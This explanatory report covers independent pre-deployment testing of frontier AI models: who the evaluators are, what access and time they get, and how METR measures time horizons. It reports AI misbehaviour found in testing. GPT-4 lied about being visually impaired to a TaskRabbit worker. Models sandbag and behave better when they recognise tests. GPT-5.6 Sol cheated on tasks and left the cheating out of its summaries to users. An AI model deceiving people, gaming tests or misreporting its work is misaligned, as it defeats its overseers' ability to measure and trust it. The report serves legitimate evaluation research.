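# Pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models by independent nonprofits, and its role in system cards

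## Who the outside evaluators are and how the practice began

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of this testing themselves. Since 2023, some of them have also let a few outside organisations, mostly nonprofits, test unreleased models for dangerous abilities or signs of deception. These companies have published part of the findings with the model. The practice started as an informal trial on two models, almost stopped for over a year, and resumed in the summer of 2024.

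### Models, checkpoints, system cards and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as GPT-4 in 2023 or Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it on further data so that its answers suit the people who rate them. Along the way they save copies, called checkpoints. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares an early version, trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. The early version was more likely to help a user find sellers of illegal goods or plan an attack. Outside evaluators who test a model before its release are testing a checkpoint, so how well their results apply to the product depends largely on how closely the checkpoint resembles it.

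A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI used the word "system" because it wanted to cover the usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring around GPT-4 as well as the model itself. Most readers first see an outside evaluator's work in the system card.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity triggers stronger protections. The idea came partly from the evaluators. METR, the best known of them, prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and published an outline of such policies in September 2023. By February 2025, METR had listed at least eight companies with such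 a policy, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. These frameworks depend on accurate measurements of capability, which is one reason it matters who does the measuring.

### Why a developer lets outsiders in

Companies keep unreleased models secret, and those in a hurry to launch have little time for outside testing. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it allows such testing anyway because it guards against blind spots and a team's tendency to confirm its own conclusions, and gives the public some reason to trust the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) credits third-party specialists with devising new ways to probe a model and judging its abilities more precisely in their own fields.

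OpenAI asks outsiders for several kinds of help. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests the model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders criticise tests that the company has run. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the tests involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for that. OpenAI also invites individual experts to try a model on realistic tasks from their own work and score how much it helps. In red teaming, outsiders try to break particular safeguards. This report focuses mainly on independent evaluation because it gives outsiders the most room to disagree.

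Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

### The organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests autonomous capabilities, meaning what an AI agent can do on a computer without a person steering it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME that METR chose this focus because such tests need less specialised expertise than biosecurity does, and because people could not simply switch off a fully autonomous system. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity based in Berkeley, California. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

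Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists contributions to 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. Apollo therefore appears in system cards more often than METR.

Apollo is no longer a nonprofit, though people still often call it one. It had operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that lends a project its charitable status. In January 2026 it began to spin off into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo argued that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet. It raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a product team, separate from its researchers, to build tools that monitor AI coding agents.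 Its first intended customers are companies at the forefront of developing or using agents, which could well include developers whose models Apollo tests.

Apollo built in some protection by reserving two seats on its board, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the third seat. The board had only three seats at the time of the announcement, so the sixth will exist only once the board grows. The new company also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price that an outside firm had assessed. The nonprofit's future was still undecided, beyond a promise to spend its remaining money on its mission. In system cards, the change from nonprofit to company falls between GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and the models of February 2026.

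SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone misuse biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures expert knowledge. Two newer sets of tasks, ABC-Bench and ABLE, measure whether an AI agent can carry out steps of a biological workflow, including using protein-design software. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asks for versions without safety filters so that it can see the underlying ability. It also helped the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators, write AEF-1, a standard on access, conflicts of interest and reporting. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* counts citations of its work in documents from all the frontier developers. Developers can run SecureBio's benchmarks on their own models, so a citation does not necessarily mean that SecureBio tested the model.

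Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in autumn 2026 for long-term work inside the company. Its task is to find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The other three are METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls all four "companies", but only Apollo and Goodfire are.

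Government institutes also test frontier models, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In its questionnaire answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI distinguished these institutes from "independent third party labs" such as METR and Apollo. The distinction matters because an institute can use its findings directly in standards and policy, while a nonprofit's influence depends mostly on what it is allowed to publish.

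Some outside evaluators are businesses. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5. Scale AI, a data company, became an approved tester for the US institute in February 2025. According to *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could test a model with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale presented this as a way to spare governments the cost of building their own test facilities.

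### The first tests, 2022 to 2023

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher there. She thought a neutral body should be developing tests for AI models, and she told TIME that she also expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. She started alone at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, and called the project ARC Evals. The project first focused on whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies of itself.

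OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and was recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe it. It gave ARC early access to several versions. ARC's team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could make more money, copy itself and become more robust. The individual tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

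In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC Evals later explained that at this stage its staff helped the agent whenever it got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do unaided.

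OpenAI's system card also described the limits of this reassuring overall result. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks being tested). It also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

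ARC Evals' first public report, on 1 August 2023, supported this. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding information in a file to fine-tuning an open-source model. They designed the tasks so that an agent that failed more than a few was unlikely to be able to replicate and adapt in the wild, though success would not prove that it could. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one researched the wrong person of the same name and made an unconvincing login page. But the team also compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version, which completed three more of the twelve tasks, a large gap that came from training unrelated to replication. ARC Evals thought casual users were unlikely to build a dangerous agent from GPT-4 or Claude, but that the four agents probably did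 not show everything the models could do.

### Independence, then a gap

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit called METR. Outsiders overestimated the 2023 tests. In March 2024 TIME described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic were then making such tests part of their plans, but METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told the magazine that "the evals are not ready."

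In a 2024 statement, METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, and called the work informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. It gave three reasons. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements and were neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the release. Their access had also been too limited for a proper evaluation. METR wanted formal arrangements with developers but wrote that it did not yet have them.

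By mid-2024, outside evaluators had little access to unreleased models. METR appeared to have received no special access to them since the first half of 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo both came out without a METR evaluation. Google DeepMind was the only developer publicly known to have recently shared a model before release with an organisation dedicated to testing dangerous capabilities, and it gave that organisation, the UK institute, only limited access. Google also gave some outside groups several weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. The obstacle was partly practical, as Anthropic said its collaboration with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff.

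### Regular evaluations from August 2024

The change came with OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which included third-party assessments. METR and Apollo both tested GPT-4o. They also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, for its release on 12 September 2024. OpenAI has since described its support for independent evaluation as continuous from GPT-4 onwards, but METR's record has a gap of almost seventeen months. The terms did improve. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that for o3, in April 2025, outside assessors had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, which ARC had lacked two years before.

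Meanwhile, METR was growing doubtful that release was the right time to test models. In January 2025 it argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. Between November 2025 and June 2026 it published no partnership evaluation of a new model. It reviewed Anthropic's own written risk assessments during that period, while Apollo continued to test successive OpenAI models.

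The table lists every evaluation that METR marks as a partnership with a developer. Three other evaluations, of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. The dates are those of METR's reports. A partnership did not always mean a test before release. For example, the report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in October 2024, four months after the model.

| Model | Date of METR's report |
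|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 17 March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 7 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 October 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 31 January 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | 4 April 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 |
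| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 |

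## Access to the model, information and time

METR's access varied widely across its twelve partnership evaluations. It had an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, while for GPT-5.6 Sol it had the final checkpoint, a second version without refusals, and the model's full reasoning. A report that a model lacks some dangerous ability is of little use unless readers also know how thoroughly the evaluator could test for it.

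In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a common vocabulary for comparing such arrangements, which separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. They worry mainly about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Better access can also prevent false positives, since an evaluator with time to repeat a surprising test may find that the result was a fluke.

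### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and sees only the text it returns. Charnock and colleagues include in this category access to earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions (which have little or no training to refuse) and the raw chain of thought, as well as the ability to switch off classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers.

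Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model on data they choose and see how the classifiers scored each prompt.

White-box access gives evaluators full access to the system. They can read and change the model's activations, and use gradients, which show how a small change to an internal value would alter the output. They can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards) and test the classifiers separately from the model.

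Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the commercial product afterwards. The product's guardrails may hide what the model can do, and request limits may keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. Any harm the tests would have predicted may already have started.

### What each kind of access can catch

A model that declines to answer a question about a virus may not know the answer or may have learned to withhold it, and it scores zero either way. Switching off the developer's filters only partly solves this problem, because the model itself can still refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but the model still refused so often on ABLE, the set of protein-design tasks, that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI, the US government institute, received a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with reduced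 refusals, but the card does not mention one for SecureBio.

SecureBio received a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls "railfree". One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* asks an agent to get genetic sequences past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. The railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, although the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the launch version would not have shown SecureBio whether the model was capable of the task.

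Raw chain of thought also helps evaluators check whether a model scored badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Its staff read 30 by hand and ran an automated monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for signs of sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. It had earlier detected 79% of a set of artificial examples, so it could have missed some real ones. METR thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely but described its evidence as weak.

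The reasoning can also contradict what the model tells its user. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets to see how it behaved when it had a reason to cheat. OpenAI reports that in its reasoning the model often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out of its summary for the user. An evaluator who saw only the final message would have missed many of these cases. But the institute did not have the full reasoning of the older models it used for comparison, so it could not say with confidence whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better or worse.

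Fine-tuning gives a better estimate than prompting of the most a model could do. A model may respond badly to a prompt because the evaluator worded it badly, and a little training on similar problems can bring out an ability that the prompt did not. Fine-tuning matters most for models that customers will be able to fine-tune themselves, since they could otherwise uncover abilities that the evaluator missed.

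Log-probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. This also saves time, which is why Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access as partial compensation when a developer cannot offer more days for testing.

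### Apollo's case for looking inside the model

The model may know it is taking a test, which weakens all the black-box methods. Models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave better when they do. Evaluators can read the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. For this reason, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concludes that evaluators who look for deception need to see the activations too.

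Its best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence of a causal effect. Outsiders cannot run this experiment with ordinary black-box access, which does not let them edit a model's reasoning.

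Anthropic found evidence that its own model, Mythos Preview, sometimes recognises tests without saying so. It trained probes, simple detectors that look for a particular pattern in the activations, and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time. A chain of thought that doesn't mention testing is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less.

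Apollo Research asks for at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Anthropic has suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so that the model treats a test more like real use, and saw some kinds of bad behaviour increase. Apollo argues that a developer that can do this should give outside evaluators an equivalent tool, which it calls a steerable endpoint. Under its general rule of parity, outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it.

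Parity is the most persuasive of these requests. If Anthropic needed to see inside its model to trust its own test results, an outsider without that view can hardly confirm them. But Apollo goes further than its evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects the result. The effect in o3 was large but partial, and o3 is only one model. The Mythos Preview figure depends on how accurate Anthropic's probes are, which outsiders cannot check. Apollo would also be one of the main recipients of the access it recommends. In January 2026, the evidence that white-box methods find more problems came mostly from models with downloadable weights, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

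### What the developer tells the evaluator

Evaluators also need information that they cannot get by prompting the model. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four groups: the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For example, a list of the dangerous topics that the developer removed from the training data suggests where to look for gaps. The system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation, may explain a refusal that would otherwise look like ignorance.

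They distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each group. For the developer's own tests, minimal disclosure might be a yes or no answer on whether its results conflict with the evaluator's. Substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes. Comprehensive disclosure includes the full reports and transcripts, from which an outsider could tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a poor test.

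Evaluators have mostly received access closer to the minimal end. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. It also stated that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company. METR said that it had not verified any of these statements.

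These assurances address real gaps. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, METR's search for sandbagging would have been nearly worthless, and METR could not have discovered this from outside in two weeks. But the assurances also make part of an independent conclusion depend on the developer's word. METR depended on OpenAI even more when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR did not consider its own measurement robust. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI also shared incidents from its internal use of the model, which showed METR some bad behaviour that a test suite might never have produced.

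### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Researchers have used log-probabilities, which look harmless, to work out a model's internal dimensions. An outsider with access to activations and gradients might recover parts of the model itself. Evaluators also work for several competing companies and may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Misuse is another concern. A helpful-only model would assist a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack, and a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Developers may also fear embarrassment if an outsider finds something alarming. Their employees also have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

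Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this. Evaluators can use many grey-box and some white-box methods through an API, which lets them send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and log what they do. For the most sensitive material, it can have evaluators work on its premises or read documents in a supervised room. Banks, medicines regulators and other bodies already use similar precautions. A dedicated contact person and a shared standard such as AEF-1 would reduce the time both sides spend negotiating.

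These precautions address concerns about secrecy better than concerns about staffing. Nearly all of them need somebody to set them up, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack people with the experience or the time. Some of the more ambitious tools are also not ready. Secure enclaves, which let an outsider test a model without seeing it and without showing the test to the model's owner, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and other privacy-preserving methods are too slow for very large computations.

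### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. They took the idea from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When the authors think it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
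| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and raw chain of thought | Minimal, but with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, custom loss functions and full access to classifiers | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

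The authors match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They think the leading companies could clearly provide AL2 today. However, AL2 combines kinds of access that companies had offered at different times, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the classifier scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to government institutes. The authors also relied on public information, so actual practice may be better than they could see.

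Even AL1 is demanding compared with the access evaluators had in the documented cases. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, all of it black-box. The 20 business days are even rarer in these cases.

### How many days evaluators get

The table below compares documented cases. The time windows for GPT-4.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are second-hand. They come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public statements that miclchen produced with Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked. It covers only evaluations with a published duration, and these may not be typical. A dash means that the source in the last column gives no details.

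| Model and evaluator | Model access | Information | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, METR | An earlier checkpoint | – | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, METR | – | – | 15 days, or "three weeks" | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo | An early snapshot (UK AISI) | – | Less than a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; the model's reasoning | Answers to the assurance checklist | Three weeks | miclchen; METR |
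| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | Two checkpoints, with visible reasoning | Answers to the checklist, some of them confidential | Two weeks | METR |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | Two checkpoints, filters off | – | 8 days (2–9 April 2026) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought | Questionnaire answers, a guide to OpenAI's Codex software, internal incidents | – | METR |
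| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio | Several checkpoints, filters off, railfree version | Advice on getting the best performance | – | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | – | – | – (report dated 22 September 2026) | METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* |

For o3, OpenAI's system card gave 15 days and METR gave three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, so they may describe the same period.

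Access periods varied from days to weeks, with no steady increase over time. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and GPT-5 for several weeks a year later. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, according to miclchen. Apollo received its first checkpoint of that model on 24 January and a second on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. This was arguably the most useful thing it could do, since a hurried result might have reassured people without good reason.

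Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If these raise concerns, the institute moves to standard tests, which involve more manual work and take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, with teams of experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks.

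The institute saves time by designing and reviewing the tests, outlining the report, and deciding how to score the answers before the model arrives. It cannot complete elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, ahead of time because the final prompts and tools depend on how the particular model responds. A short testing window therefore tends to reduce elicitation most, and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

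### The calendar for GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had one of the longest documented windows. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Barnes said that increased access and better evaluation science had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

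METR had 17 working days from the first checkpoint to the preliminary results, including the first and last days. In that time it measured the model's capabilities, used automated review to search the model's reasoning for deliberate underperformance and cheating, and obtained OpenAI's answers to the checklist. By the UK institute's timings, this is enough for a round of light tests followed by a round of standard ones, but not for the most thorough kind.

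After the preliminary results, only three full working days remained before release. METR's next evaluation for OpenAI illustrates what can happen in such a short time. METR received a second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. A day later, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent a preliminary report on 14 November. So an evaluator can repeat automated tests within days if everything is already set up.

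METR also did not have time to run its own agent software and OpenAI's Codex on the same set of tasks, so it could not compare them exactly. It checked the visible reasoning in a sample of runs instead of in all its main tests. METR had access to an endpoint with visible reasoning from the second day, but OpenAI had not agreed to delete the data that METR sent through it, and evaluators generally try to keep developers from obtaining their tests.

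For GPT-5, three working days would similarly have allowed METR to correct a figure or repeat a suspicious run, but not to build a new test for a problem that first appeared in the preliminary results. If OpenAI had retrained the model in response, METR would have needed to start again with the new version. The time from the first checkpoint to the eve of release was exactly 20 business days, which the EU's Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. It is unclear from public information whether METR still had access in the last of those days.

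### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

Developers keep training a model, and changing its safeguards, while outsiders test it. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a drawback of a longer testing window is that the version an evaluator receives 20 business days before launch may differ more from the product than one received in the last week. In 2023, ARC Evals compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version and found that such differences can matter a great deal.

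A checkpoint that is weaker than the released model makes that model look safer than it is, while one that refuses less makes it look easier to misuse than it is. Evaluators usually do not know what the developer changed, so it is hard for them to dismiss even small differences in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that the checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version. Such retesting can reveal a mistake, but only after customers have the model.

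The UK AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer will release. The evaluator could then spend weeks on the slow work and repeat a smaller set of tests on the final version. The institute says that how to define and check "sufficiently similar" is an open scientific question. METR followed roughly this pattern with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mostly out of necessity. It ran two long, manually scored tasks three times each on an early checkpoint and twice each on the later one, and the model failed every time. The matching results give some reason to trust the earlier tests, but five failures on each task cannot rule out a small improvement in the later version.

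Evaluators also depend on the developer to tell them which version they have. SecureBio reported its main results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Evaluators who see only the model's answers can't easily confirm this before release. Afterwards, they can at least run the same questions on the public model and compare the results.

Safeguards are harder to test early than abilities because they include filters outside the model, which the developer may adjust until release. SecureBio needed those filters off to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It waited until OpenAI had released the model to its first customers before testing it again with the filters on to see how well they worked.

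## How METR measures autonomous capability

METR usually expresses what a model can do on its own as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although the model may finish them much faster. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because new models kept reaching the top of existing tests and scores on different tests were hard to compare. Time horizons put very different models on one scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

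### Tasks and human times

The original test had 170 tasks from three collections. Kwa and colleagues created 66 tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, which METR counts as eight hours each.

In one of the shortest tasks, the model has to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, the model has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task, so each one needs a clear measure of success.

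To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

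METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it, and counts only successful attempts. A task that half the people failed can therefore be assigned the same length as one that everyone finished. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people failed almost half of their attempts (272 of 558). For another 21 tasks, METR used its researchers' estimates of the length.

A task's measured length also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and METR staff fix problems in METR's code, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. If the same ratio held, someone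 who knew the project well might need only seven to 24 minutes.

### Running the model

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to an agent program, often called a scaffold. The program runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for its next step. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It keeps these tasks separate from the real test to avoid tuning its setup to that test.

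METR has the model attempt each task six times, compared with about eight in the 2025 paper. Each attempt starts from scratch, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, with no partial credit. Where a task has a numerical score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For the RE-Bench problems, that is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

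METR then searches the results for cheating, automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious attempts. It also checks whether the model had enough text to work with. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The evaluator's setup, including the agent program, can affect a model's score. In January 2026 METR moved from its own test software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. When METR ran the same tasks on both, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, probably because the old agent program got slightly better performance from them. The differences were small compared with the overall uncertainty.

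### The curve and the horizon

METR now has a length for each task and a set of passes and fails for each model. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the relationship between them:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(log2 h - log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success. METR fits h and b to the results. The 50% horizon is h, since the two logarithms cancel when t equals h and p(t) is then one half. The slope b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from four hours to eight.

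METR's January 2026 estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.6. At the 80% horizon, p(t) is 0.8, so the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Setting 0.6 × (log2 320 - log2 t) equal to 1.386 puts t about 2.31 halvings below 320 minutes. Halving 2.31 times means dividing by about 4.96, so the 80% horizon is about 65 minutes.

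So this model would complete half of the tasks that take a person a little over five hours, and four out of five tasks that take about an hour. The same curve predicts a 28% success rate on 16-hour tasks and puts the 99% horizon at about a minute and a half. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

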